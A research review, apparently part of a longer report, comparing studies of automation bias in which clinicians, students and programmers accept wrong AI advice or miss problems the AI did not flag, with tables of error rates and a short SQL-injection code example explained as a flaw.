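The software raises sensitivity from 80.7% to 83.7%, because readers find 60 more of the marked cancers and 30 fewer of the unmarked ones. If detection of unmarked cancers falls by 21 points, the software only has to raise detection of marked cancers by 3.4 points to break even. If it falls by 32 points, as Taib and colleagues measured, the software has to raise detection of marked cancers by 5.2 points.

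AI helps some women and harms others. In Song's study, AI was more likely to miss cancers that were small, looked slow-growing or were in dense breast tissue, so omission errors should be more common among women with these cancers. As a group, these women are not necessarily worse off, because AI also finds some similar cancers that readers would have missed. Among women with extremely dense breasts in MASAI, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60.0% without it.

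## How often do radiologists and pathologists adopt a wrong AI reading?

Some AI products give a reading for every case, such as a suspicion rating for a mammogram or a grade for a tissue sample. Accepting a wrong reading is a commission error, even if the reading was "benign" and the resulting untreated cancer looks like an omission.

AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) instead defines the errors by their outcome. Commission means diagnosing cancer in a normal mammogram, and omission means calling a mammogram with cancer normal. By that definition, accepting a wrong AI rating can produce either error, depending on which way the AI was wrong.

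### The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues

Much of the later work refers to the 2023 experiment in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which runs from 1 (normal) to 5 (very likely cancer). The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a rating for each mammogram, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

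Sánchez (2026) explains in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the run of correct suggestions made the system credible. The 18 correct diagnoses before the wrong one in the life-support simulation had a similar effect. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives the size and experience of each group.

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
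|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Average experience with mammograms | 5 months | 13 months | 130 months |
| Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |

Of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, inexperienced radiologists rated an average of 2.4 correctly, and very experienced ones rated 5.5 correctly. Suggestions that were too high also swayed the inexperienced group most, with an average bias score of 4.0, compared with 2.4 and 1.2 in the other groups. The inexperienced radiologists rated the system's accuracy nine out of ten and their own skill two out of ten, although the system was right on only 38 of the 50 mammograms.

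The error rates can overstate how often radiologists adopt the AI's reading, because a radiologist can be wrong without agreeing with the AI. If the correct rating is 2 and the AI suggests 4, a radiologist who chooses 3 has made a mistake but has not adopted the suggestion. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, counts automation bias only when the resident's answer matches the AI's wrong one.

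The experiment also had no unaided comparison, so it cannot give an excess error rate. The 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. If their unaided accuracy were 50%, each effect would account for about 30 points.

Some of the images that real AI misreads are ambiguous enough to mislead people too, and others show something harmless that a radiologist recognises at once. The errors that researchers assign to a simulated aid may not have the same mix. Sánchez adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists at every level can be misled, but it does not show how often this happens in a clinic.

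In a related experiment, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*) gave 92 radiologists 15 mammography cases and let them click a button to see a simulated AI suggestion for each breast. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong, four too high and four too low, and six of the eight were off by only one category. The radiologists' ratings followed the wrong suggestions as well as the right ones, so the effect also occurs when people can choose whether to see the advice.

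### False alarms on brain scans

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested a commercial AI product. Nine radiologists, three at each of three levels of experience, examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. They read every scan once with the software and once without it, at least four weeks apart.

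The software had raised false alarms on ten of the scans, half of them on harmless loops in a blood vessel. When radiologists used the software, they had to look at its marks before the original images. The researchers had also shown them five correct examples beforehand to build trust.

| Responses to the ten false alarms (30 readings per group) | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommended a follow-up scan** | | |
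| Inexperienced | 10 (33%) | 22 (73%) |
| Moderately experienced | 11 (37%) | 12 (40%) |
| Very experienced | 11 (37%) | 9 (30%) |
| **Certain that there was no aneurysm** | | |
| Inexperienced | 19 (63%) | 7 (23%) |
| Moderately experienced | 18 (60%) | 14 (47%) |
| Very experienced | 19 (63%) | 19 (63%) |

For inexperienced readers, the false alarms raised the rate of unnecessary follow-up by 40 percentage points. All of the increase was in MRI scans, not the more invasive X-ray examination of the arteries. Even without AI, each group recommended follow-up for about a third of the places the AI wrongly flagged, so many of them must have looked suspicious to people too.

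The three very experienced readers showed no sign of being swayed, but three is too few to rule out a modest effect. Experienced radiologists may also behave differently at work. Some told the researchers that they might recommend follow-up for an unlikely aneurysm to avoid legal trouble if the AI turned out to be right.

Following the software also greatly helped the inexperienced readers, who found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. The study did not test what happens when the software misses an aneurysm. Many readers were not very concerned about such misses and assumed that the makers had designed the software to miss very little.

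Most alarms in routine use would be false because aneurysms are rare. Kim and colleagues assume that 2% of patients have one and that the AI has a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5%. The AI would then raise a false alarm on about 16% of all scans, and only about one alarm in ten would be correct. If inexperienced readers responded as they did in the experiment, they would recommend roughly 65 extra follow-ups per 1,000 scans. The real number would probably be lower, since people who see mostly false alarms tend to take alarms less seriously.

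### Correct answers that pathologists changed

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) examined how often AI turns a right answer into a wrong one. Twenty-eight pathology professionals, just over half of whom had more than 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with estimates from a real AI model. In each round, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each.

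An estimate counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true share of tumour cells, because one DNA sequencing method needs at least 25%. Participants switched to the AI's side of this threshold in 67 of the 560 aided estimates. The AI was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38. Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7% (38 out of 560) and cite a review of earlier medical studies that found 6% to 11%.

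This 7% is a share of all aided estimates, including those for which the AI was right, whereas the error rates in the mammography experiment cover only cases in which the AI's suggestion was wrong. If the AI was on the wrong side of the cutoff for five of the 20 images, the 38 errors would be 27% of the 140 estimates in which this error was possible.

The AI may not have caused all 38 changes. A pathologist who estimates 27% one week might estimate 23% two weeks later even without AI, and nobody estimated the same images twice without it to measure this variation. However, the 38 wrong estimates were off by an average of 24 percentage points, so many were far from the correct value.

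By the 25% rule, the AI caused more errors than it corrected, but it improved the accuracy of estimates on average. The typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. An aid can bring most estimates closer to the truth and still move some to the wrong side of a threshold that affects treatment.

Participants switched to a wrong answer 19 times out of 280 both with and without the time pressure of a countdown. The countdown did make them rely more on the AI. Their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it completely).

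Rosbach and colleagues also conclude that time pressure made the errors more severe, because the wrong estimates were off by 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. This evidence is weak because each condition had only 19 errors and they varied widely, so a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. The pressure on pathologists at work is also different, because it comes from the number of samples they have to get through and not from a timer on each one.

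### Carcinomas that the AI graded too low

*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) reports wrong reassurance from a real AI model. Eight pathologists graded 115 slides of throat tissue with and without AI, in random order and at least two weeks apart. The possible grades were normal tissue, low-grade and high-grade dysplasia (precancerous change), and invasive carcinoma. The AI displayed a grade for every slide.

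The published figures imply that the AI graded six of the 39 carcinoma slides too low. Eight pathologists read each of these six slides, and they missed the carcinoma in 19 of the 48 AI-assisted readings (40%). But the pathologist had recognised the carcinoma without AI in only five of those 19 cases. The AI probably did not cause the other 14 misses, so the 40% greatly overstates its effect.

One head and neck specialist rejected the AI's grade of low-grade dysplasia and chose high-grade instead, which was also wrong but less dangerous. Two less experienced pathologists accepted the AI's incorrect grades of low-grade dysplasia or normal tissue.

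Across all the carcinoma slides, the pathologists' sensitivity rose from 82.7% without AI to 88.8% with it, or from about 54 misses in 312 readings to 35. In most of the misses with AI that did not involve a wrong AI grade, the pathologist had disagreed with the AI's correct identification of a carcinoma.

### Second readers who corrected the AI more than their colleagues

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* gives evidence in the other direction. In its experiment, four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women. The researchers randomly assigned each case a first reading from either AI or one of five other radiologists, and randomly decided whether to tell the second reader which it was. The AI's marks looked the same as the radiologists' marks. Second readers could accept or remove the marks or add their own, and their decision was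 final.

Second readers were better at correcting the AI than at correcting a human first reader. After accounting for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that reading came from AI (odds ratio 2.14). Most of this advantage came from second readers removing the AI's false alarms.

This may be because radiologists are more sceptical of AI or because its mistakes are easier to spot. The details suggest that easier-to-spot mistakes are part of the reason. Second readers rejected 63% of the AI's false alarms on large, benign calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses. A radiologist reading first would probably not have marked many of the calcium deposits.

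Scepticism seems to matter too. Second readers corrected errors in 19.1% of cases when they knew the first reader was AI and in 13.6% when they did not. The researchers decided at random whom to tell, so easier mistakes cannot explain the difference. But Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was presented as coming from AI or from a human expert. The second readers in the screening study had read a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes, so knowing that a mark came from AI gave them a specific reason to check it.

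Second readers' scepticism about the AI led them to dismiss 13 cancers that it had correctly marked, but they dismissed none that a radiologist had marked. Across AI and human first readings combined, they accepted 201 of 394 false alarms (51%) and failed to find 32 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed. Those 32 resemble the cancers that older detection software left unmarked, since the second reader saw no mark on them.

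### Why the results differ

| Study | Readers | How often the aid was wrong | Judgement without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists, from beginners to experts | 12 of the last 40 mammograms | None |
| Kim and colleagues | 9 radiologists, from beginners to experts | False alarms on 10 of 20 scans | In a separate session, before or after |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology professionals, mostly experienced | Substantial errors on about half of 20 images | Two weeks earlier |
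| Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues | 8 pathologists, including 3 specialists | Grade too low on 6 of 39 carcinomas | In a separate session, before or after |
| *Human–AI interaction* | 4 radiologists with 3 to 18 years' experience | About 26% of readings | None before seeing the first reading |

Experience gave some protection wherever researchers examined it, but the amount varied. In the tumour-cell study, people with more years in the profession relied less on the AI. Very experienced radiologists ignored false alarms on brain scans, but those reading mammograms gave wrong ratings to more than half of the cases with wrong AI suggestions.

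A likely reason is that some AI readings are easier to check than others. An expert can follow a blood vessel through neighbouring images and see that a supposed aneurysm is only a loop. Radiologists have no similar way to check whether a mammogram should be rated 3 or 4. Even when the AI's suggestion was correct, very experienced radiologists gave a different rating 18% of the time. Sánchez also suggests that people follow wrong advice when they cannot easily check it, but none of these studies tested the idea directly.

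It is harder to tell whether judging first helps, because none of the studies compared it with seeing the AI first on the same task. In the tumour-cell study, participants had made their own estimates two weeks earlier and may well have forgotten them. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, radiologists assessed lung scans immediately before they saw the AI's results. They then changed their estimate of the chance of cancer in 32 of 140 assessments (23%) and their follow-up advice in 12 (9%), usually towards greater concern. Some of these changes were presumably improvements, so the figures don't show what share of wrong AI advice the radiologists adopted.

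In both breast imaging studies, the AI was wrong about a quarter of the time, so its error rate does not explain the contrast between their results. The radiologists' preparation differed much more. Those in the study by Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions in a row, while those in the other study began with a list of the AI's typical mistakes.

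## Which error is more common?

The answer depends on whether researchers compare total errors or the increase caused by the software. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, medical students made more omission errors than commission errors when the software was wrong, but its mistakes raised the commission rate about twice as much as the omission rate.

The rankings differ because the two mistakes had very different rates without software (49.1% for missing a dangerous drug and 7.4% for withholding a safe one). A student who prescribed every drug on the list would have missed every dangerous one and withheld no safe ones. Inattentive students therefore missed dangerous drugs with or without software, but they needed a reason to withhold a safe drug, and the false alert gave them one. The alert also made withholding easy, because students could remove the drug immediately but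 had to enter a reason to keep it.

The ranking by excess error is steadier than the ranking by raw error rate. Lyell and colleagues used short drug lists, short lists with an interruption, and long lists. Commission errors rose about twice as much as omission errors in all three conditions (65.8 against 33.3 points, 53.5 against 24.5, and 51.7 against 26.7). The raw rate was 10 to 20 points higher for omission errors than for commission errors in all three, but that difference was statistically significant only in the condition with an interruption.

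The design could have inflated both rates, because whenever the software was wrong, it missed the dangerous drug and gave a false alert in the same case. People who have found one problem often stop looking for others, which radiologists call satisfaction of search. Every list contained exactly one dangerous drug, so a student who had come to expect one might have accepted the false alert and stopped looking. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) describes a fault-detection experiment by Müller and colleagues in which this combination did more harm than a miss and a false alarm separately.

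### Missing advice and wrong advice

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) tested the two failures on separate groups. Participants ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that worked perfectly for several trials. The aid then failed without warning, giving one group no advice and another group wrong advice. A control group never had an aid. This was the first failure either aided group had seen, so neither had learned to expect it. Earlier comparisons had confounded the type of failure with how much people expected it.

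Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. People whose advice was missing took longer and were somewhat less accurate.

This is good evidence that wrong advice does more damage than no advice, but missing advice is probably a milder failure than a missing alarm. Someone who expects a recommendation and doesn't get one can tell that the aid has stopped helping, while a pilot gets no such clue when an alarm fails to sound. Still, commission errors were also more common in Skitka's flying task, where the aid did fail silently. In the follow-up, 144 students averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of six opportunities for each.

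### Radiologists with an AI that was wrong in both directions

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, a simulated AI labelled every image "normal" or "abnormal", and it was wrong about four cancers and eight healthy patients. The analysis covers five radiologists, because a sixth had partly seen through the cover story.

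The AI gave a verdict on every image, so the experiment compares two kinds of wrong advice, false all-clears and false alarms, rather than advice with no advice. Without AI, the radiologists missed the four cancers in 2.7% of readings and recommended needless scans for the eight healthy patients in 51.4%. With AI, they missed the cancers in 20.7% to 33.0% of readings and recommended needless scans in 80.5% to 86.0%, depending on the session.

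The next table applies four ways of counting to both experiments. The X-ray figures come from the session in which the AI's errors did the most harm.

| | Dangerous drug missed | Safe drug withheld | Cancer missed | Needless scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate with wrong aid | 77.8% | 64.3% | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Increase over unaided rate | 28.7 points | 56.9 points | 30.3 points | 34.6 points |
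| Multiple of unaided rate | 1.6 | 8.7 | 12 | 1.7 |
| Share of unaided successes lost | 56% | 61% | 31% | 71% |

On the X-rays, needless scans were far more common than missed cancers, but the AI raised both rates by nearly the same number of percentage points. Relative to the unaided rate, missed cancers rose much more. No single row is correct. The raw rate measures how often people decide wrongly once the aid has failed, and the increase measures how many of those errors the aid added. The multiple is the least useful, because even a small increase produces a large multiple when people rarely make the mistake on their own.

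The X-ray percentages are also imprecise. Five radiologists each read four cancer cases per session, making 20 decisions in total, so a single miss would be 5% of them. The 2.7% figure is an estimate from a statistical model.

The choice of images also affects the comparison. Bernstein and colleagues say in a supplement that they picked the AI's errors from images that the radiologists had tended to judge correctly in the first session. Some of that success was probably luck, which would make the unaided error rates look too low. But the healthy patients they chose were hard to judge, because crowded blood vessels or overlapping shadows could pass for disease. Without AI, the radiologists correctly cleared only 48.6% of them, compared with 77.3% of the other healthy patients.

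The three AI sessions differed in what the radiologists saw or believed. When the AI drew a box around each suspicious area, the radiologists missed the four cancers 20.7% of the time instead of 33.0%, though the box session always came last. When they believed the company behind the AI would delete the AI's verdict from the patient's file, the rate of needless scans fell from 86.0% to 80.5%. Neither change had a statistically significant effect on the other error.

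### The same image, wrong in either direction

Missed cancers and false alarms occur on different images, so a difference in their rates may partly reflect how difficult the images are. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, avoided this problem by using an invented disease. Online participants judged whether a tissue sample contained more dark cells or more light ones. Half had read that mostly dark cells meant disease, and the other half that mostly light cells did. The same wrong suggestion about the same picture was therefore a false alarm for one group and false reassurance for the other.

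In their second experiment, participants who were not warned about AI errors followed 35% of the false alarms and 24% of the false reassurances. Warned participants followed 15% and 19%, respectively. The direction of the AI's error had no statistically significant effect overall. The effect fell just short of significance in the third experiment (p = 0.06), where people also tended to make more errors after false alarms. It was significant in the first (p = 0.003), which had not been designed to test it.

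People may be slightly more likely to accept the AI's false alarms than its misses, perhaps because missing a disease seems worse than wrongly suspecting one. This difference is small compared with the effect of the wrong advice itself. In the third experiment, participants with AI misjudged about a third of the samples on which it was wrong, compared with 4% for participants without it.

A newer clinical study also reports both directions. Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026), in *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, had 13 American physicians examine 750 ultrasound images with and without software that labels each possible abnormality "suspected" or "not suspected". The physicians followed the software in 70% of the cases in which it missed an abnormality and about 76% of those in which it raised a false alarm. (The paper gives slightly inconsistent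 figures for the false alarms.)

Without the software, the physicians missed 45.8% of all abnormalities and raised false alarms on 19.3% of normal images. Subtracting these rates from those for the images the software misread gives increases of 24 and 57 points, close to those in the prescribing experiment. The true increases are likely to be smaller, because the unaided rates cover all the images and the misread ones were probably harder than average. The physicians may also have missed more when working alone because nobody had told them which eight abnormalities the software covered. The software's maker took part in the study.

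### The studies side by side

The table gives error rates when the aid was wrong, with the unaided rate in brackets.

| Study | Task and people | Aid's output when it missed a problem | Problems missed | False alarms or wrong directives followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyell and colleagues | Prescribing; 120 medical students | No alert | 77.8% (49.1%) | 64.3% (7.4%) |
| Skitka and colleagues | Simulated flying; 80 students | No alert | 41% (3%) | 65% (not measured) |
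| Dixon and colleagues | Watching a gauge while steering; 32 students | No alarm | 5% (not reported) | 35% (not reported) |
| Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues | Mammograms; 39 readers | No prompt | 79% (54%) | 8% (13%) |
| Taib and colleagues | Mammograms; 10 readers | No mark | 61% (29%) | 61% (79%) |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Chest X-rays; 5 radiologists | "Normal" | 20.7–33.0% (2.7%) | 80.5–86.0% (51.4%) |
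| Vicente and Matute, second experiment, no warning | Invented disease; 98 adults | Negative diagnosis | 24% (no unaided group) | 35% (no unaided group) |
| Morisset and colleagues | Fetal ultrasound; 13 physicians | "Not suspected" | 70% (45.8% on all abnormal images) | 76% (19.3% on all normal images) |

Only the first five rows, in which the aid was silent, concern omission errors in the strict sense.

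### Why many experiments cannot detect omissions

People can make an omission error only when the aid gives no prompt and they can still act. Many experiments use an aid that answers every question, so they can measure only commission errors.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person decided from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. In the rounds the researchers analysed, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time (20 of 516), and members of the public did so 9.0% of the time (143 of 1,592).

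These rates are low partly because the totals include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups. Even these figures probably include people who had nothing to change because their first answer was already wrong. The totals of 516 and 1,592 are close to the number of easier rounds with AI advice that the design would produce, so the researchers can't have excluded many rounds.

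The public's errors are also harder to interpret than the cadets'. In practice rounds with no time limit, members of the public identified 52% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing and 77% for the cadets. People who could not read the evidence were not ignoring it when they took the aid's advice. The adjusted estimates allow for practice scores, but no adjustment can show what people would have done if they had understood the task.

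These findings do not cover omissions, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. Everyone who received AI advice got a definite identification, and people who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer. The lower rate among cadets is therefore no evidence that they would notice a threat that an aid failed to flag.

Other studies include both kinds of AI error but report them in a way that makes it impossible to rank them. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes an experiment in which nurses performed 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading AI predictions than with no AI. The performance score combines too little concern for emergency patients with too much concern for other patients.

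*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports that most of the radiologists rightly disagreed with the AI on 52 occasions when it had missed a fracture and on 24 when it had reported one that did not exist. The AI may have made more misses than false alarms, and these counts leave out the errors that most of the radiologists accepted, so the difference does not establish that radiologists resist misses better than false alarms.

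### Errors that leave a record

Counts from everyday practice favour commission errors for a different reason, which is that omission errors are harder to detect. If a doctor obeys a false drug alert, the software can log the alert and the cancelled prescription. If the software fails to give an alert, the log contains only an ordinary prescription. To identify an omission error, an investigator would have to discover that the drug was dangerous, that the software should have flagged it, and that the doctor would have noticed the danger if not relying on the software.

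The same difference exists in legal documents drafted with AI. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a judge or an opponent can look up a fabricated citation in a legal database, but nothing in the document points to a binding precedent that the AI left out. Someone has to repeat the research to find it. A tally of court cases will therefore include many invented citations and few missing precedents, whatever their true proportions.

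The standard of proof can have a similar effect. *One note in three* (2026) examined the errors of three AI scribes, programs that write clinical notes from recorded consultations. Its initial search found 1,284 possible omissions, but checking confirmed only about 6% of them, compared with about 25% of suspected fabrications. If omissions had been confirmed at the same rate as fabrications, they would have been the largest category of error. In the final count, they made up a much smaller share of errors than in earlier studies, one of which put them at 76%. These are the software's errors, not its users', but anyone counting users' omissions has the same difficulty in proving that something is missing.

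When researchers plant the errors, they know where every omission is, and the difference can disappear. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing clinical text caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions and about the same share of the planted factual errors.

Breast screening is a partial exception among field settings, because screening programmes track interval cancers. But commission errors may really be more common there, since false alarms far outnumber misses when a problem is rare. A high count of commission errors can therefore reflect better records, more opportunities to make them or a stronger tendency to follow the aid, and the count alone is not enough to distinguish these causes.

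### Which patterns hold across tasks

The most consistent result is that people missed more problems when an aid failed to flag them than when they had no aid. In the four experiments in the table that compared these conditions, the difference was between 25 and 38 percentage points. This range is narrow for such different people and tasks, especially since the raw miss rates ran from 41% to 79%. With only four experiments, some of the agreement may be chance.

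The effect of false alarms varies far more. In prescribing, they raised the error rate by 57 percentage points. In the two mammography experiments, readers wrongly recalled falsely marked cases less often with the software than without it, by 5 and 18 points. On brain scans, false alarms raised the error rate by 40 points for inexperienced radiologists but did not raise it for very experienced ones.

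Neither error is more common in general. Commission errors increased more when students received a specific warning or instruction, and omission errors increased more when experienced readers received marks on an image. This could be because a mark only shows where to look, while a drug alert includes a reason and a way to comply. Or it could be because experts can recognise a false alarm, but their expertise helps little in parts of the image they have not searched.

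The experiments cannot separate these explanations, because the students and the experts did different tasks with different aids. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) describes a similar problem in research on AI that explains its recommendations. Some studies found that users followed wrong advice, and others found little sign of it. The survey attributes such contradictions partly to poor descriptions of the tasks and too little testing with the intended users. A fair test would give novices and experts the same cases, with an aid that sometimes only marks a problem and sometimes recommends what to do about it.

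## Do programmers accept flawed code from AI assistants?

AI coding tools write code that programmers can accept or reject, and they also review code and flag problems. Programmers can therefore make both kinds of error, sometimes with the same tool on the same file.

AI now writes a large share of new code, at least in some companies. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*). Google's engineers still have to approve that code. In a survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of their code in 2025. The share for the whole industry is unknown. Fraga (2026) reports in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* that by October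 Pichai no longer considered the percentage a useful measure at Google.

### The two errors in code

Suppose a programmer asks for a function that adds a student to a database, and the assistant suggests this:

```javascript
function addStudent(name, age) {
  db.run("INSERT INTO STUDENTS VALUES ('" + name + "', " + age + ")");
}
```

The function works for ordinary names. But it pastes the name directly into a database command, so an attacker who types a command instead of a name can get the database to run it. This flaw is called SQL injection, and the usual fix is to pass the name to the database separately, as data. Accepting the suggestion is a commission error, because the flaw is in a line the programmer can see and check.

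Now suppose an AI agent writes a function that should add up a customer's approved charges and subtract any refunds:

```python
def balance(charges):
    total = 0
    for charge in charges:
        if charge.status == "approved":
            total += charge.amount
    return total
```

These lines are correct, but the line that subtracts refunds is missing. A programmer who doesn't notice this makes an omission error, as does one who relies on an AI reviewer and misses a bug it didn't mention.

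Errors of omission and commission are harder to separate in programming than in a cockpit, because a programmer who overlooks a missing line also accepts the function that lacks it. A single line of code can lead to both errors. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) describes an AI-written check for a function that should report whether any two numbers in a list are close together. The check wrongly ignores pairs of equal numbers, and it tests nothing when the function returns false. Most experiments on AI-written code count flaws without separating the two kinds of error.

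### The first controlled studies

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, up to two hours to complete five programming tasks with security risks. Thirty-three could use an assistant built on Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and 14 could not. Everyone could search the web.

| Share of solutions that were secure | With AI | Without AI |
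|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one directory only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a student to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

The group with AI did worse on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in encryption, where 52% of solutions written with AI were insecure, compared with 14% of those written without AI. The rest were secure, partly secure or impossible to judge. But the smaller group was so small that each person in it accounts for seven percentage points, and the effect across all the tasks fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

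The result for the database task is uncertain. Perry and colleagues write that 36% of the people with AI and 7% of those without it produced code vulnerable to SQL injection, but their table gives 21% for the group without AI. Their p-value of 0.041 matches the 7% figure. If 21% is correct, the difference is not statistically significant.

On every task, people with AI rated their solutions as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Within the AI group, those who wrote secure code trusted the assistant less than those who wrote insecure code. Some participants searched the web and learned the safe way to restrict file access, and Perry and colleagues suggest that people with AI may have searched less. If so, they used the assistant's answer instead of searching for information, which is how Mosier and Skitka described automation bias in pilots.

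In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) found a much smaller effect. They gave 58 students two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C, a language in which memory errors easily become security holes. Half of the students received suggestions from a Codex model. The researchers then searched the programs for flaws by hand.

Functions that compiled (meaning the computer could translate them into a working form) contained an average of 2.21 severe flaws when students had AI and 2.09 when they didn't. Per line of code, the AI group had slightly fewer severe flaws, and a statistical test ruled out a rate more than 10% higher than the other group's. However, the students with AI completed more functions, so their programs contained 451 severe flaws in total, compared with 290 in the other group's.

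The choice of language may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Perry's only C task was the only one on which the AI group did not do worse. Students in Sandoval's study made so many memory mistakes on their own that the assistant could add few more. In Perry's Python tasks, security often depended on choosing the right library or method, so a single bad suggestion could make the whole solution insecure. The studies also used different measures, and Sandoval's students had two weeks, which left far more time for checking than the two hours in Perry's study.

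### Which flaws did the assistant add?

Sandoval and colleagues traced 564 flaws in the AI group's programs to their origin. Students had typed 63% of them, and 36% came from suggestions they had accepted, with or without changes. Since the students had typed about 60% of the code, the accepted suggestions had about as many flaws per line as the students' own work.

A student who accepted a flawed suggestion might have made the same mistake without it, so tracing a flaw to the assistant does not prove that the assistant caused it. Twenty-four students with AI made one common mistake, which left the program using memory that it had already released. The mistake first appeared in a suggestion for 17 of them and in the student's own code for the other seven. In five of those seven cases, the assistant then suggested the same mistake, probably because such models continue the patterns they are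 given. The mistake was more common among students with AI than among those without it, so the assistant probably added some of these errors. The most severe type of flaw, writing beyond the end of a block of memory, was about equally common in both groups.

Other studies measured flaws in AI-written code without a human comparison group. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites an early test in which about 40% of 1,689 programs written by GitHub Copilot were vulnerable. It also cites the BaxBench benchmark, where attackers could exploit about half of the AI-written server programs that otherwise worked correctly. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports Wessling's finding that 45% of AI-written samples failed security tests and that newer models did no better.

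These figures apply only to the models tested, and they count opportunities for error. They do not show how many of the flaws a programmer would have caught, or how many a person would have introduced on the same task. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025), an analysis of public code, calls for experiments that compare human and AI solutions to identical tasks.

### Planted flaws

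More recent experiments give programmers AI-written code with known flaws. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills supervised an agent that wrote the code for six small tasks. Two of the six solutions were correct, two failed the automatic checks, and two had a silent defect, which the checks did not detect. The refund example above is based on one of these two. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

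Participants left 43 of the 71 silent defects (61%) in the finished code. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, and advanced programmers fixed 57%.

The researchers' records show where the checking failed in the 43 cases:

| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
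| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect, but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not fix it | 4 |

Most people did check something, but not every check could expose the flaw. In the refund task, a test with a charge and an equal refund exposes it, because the balance should be zero and isn't, but a test with a cancelled charge does not. Far more participants never got a revealing result than the five who got one and overlooked it. Those five were much like the students in the life-support task who opened the right readings and still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

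After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, so many of the earlier failures were not due to a lack of skill. The experiment had no group that wrote the code unaided, and some participants might have forgotten the refunds even without the assistant. The share of defects fixed also ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so a different selection of tasks could have produced a very different average.

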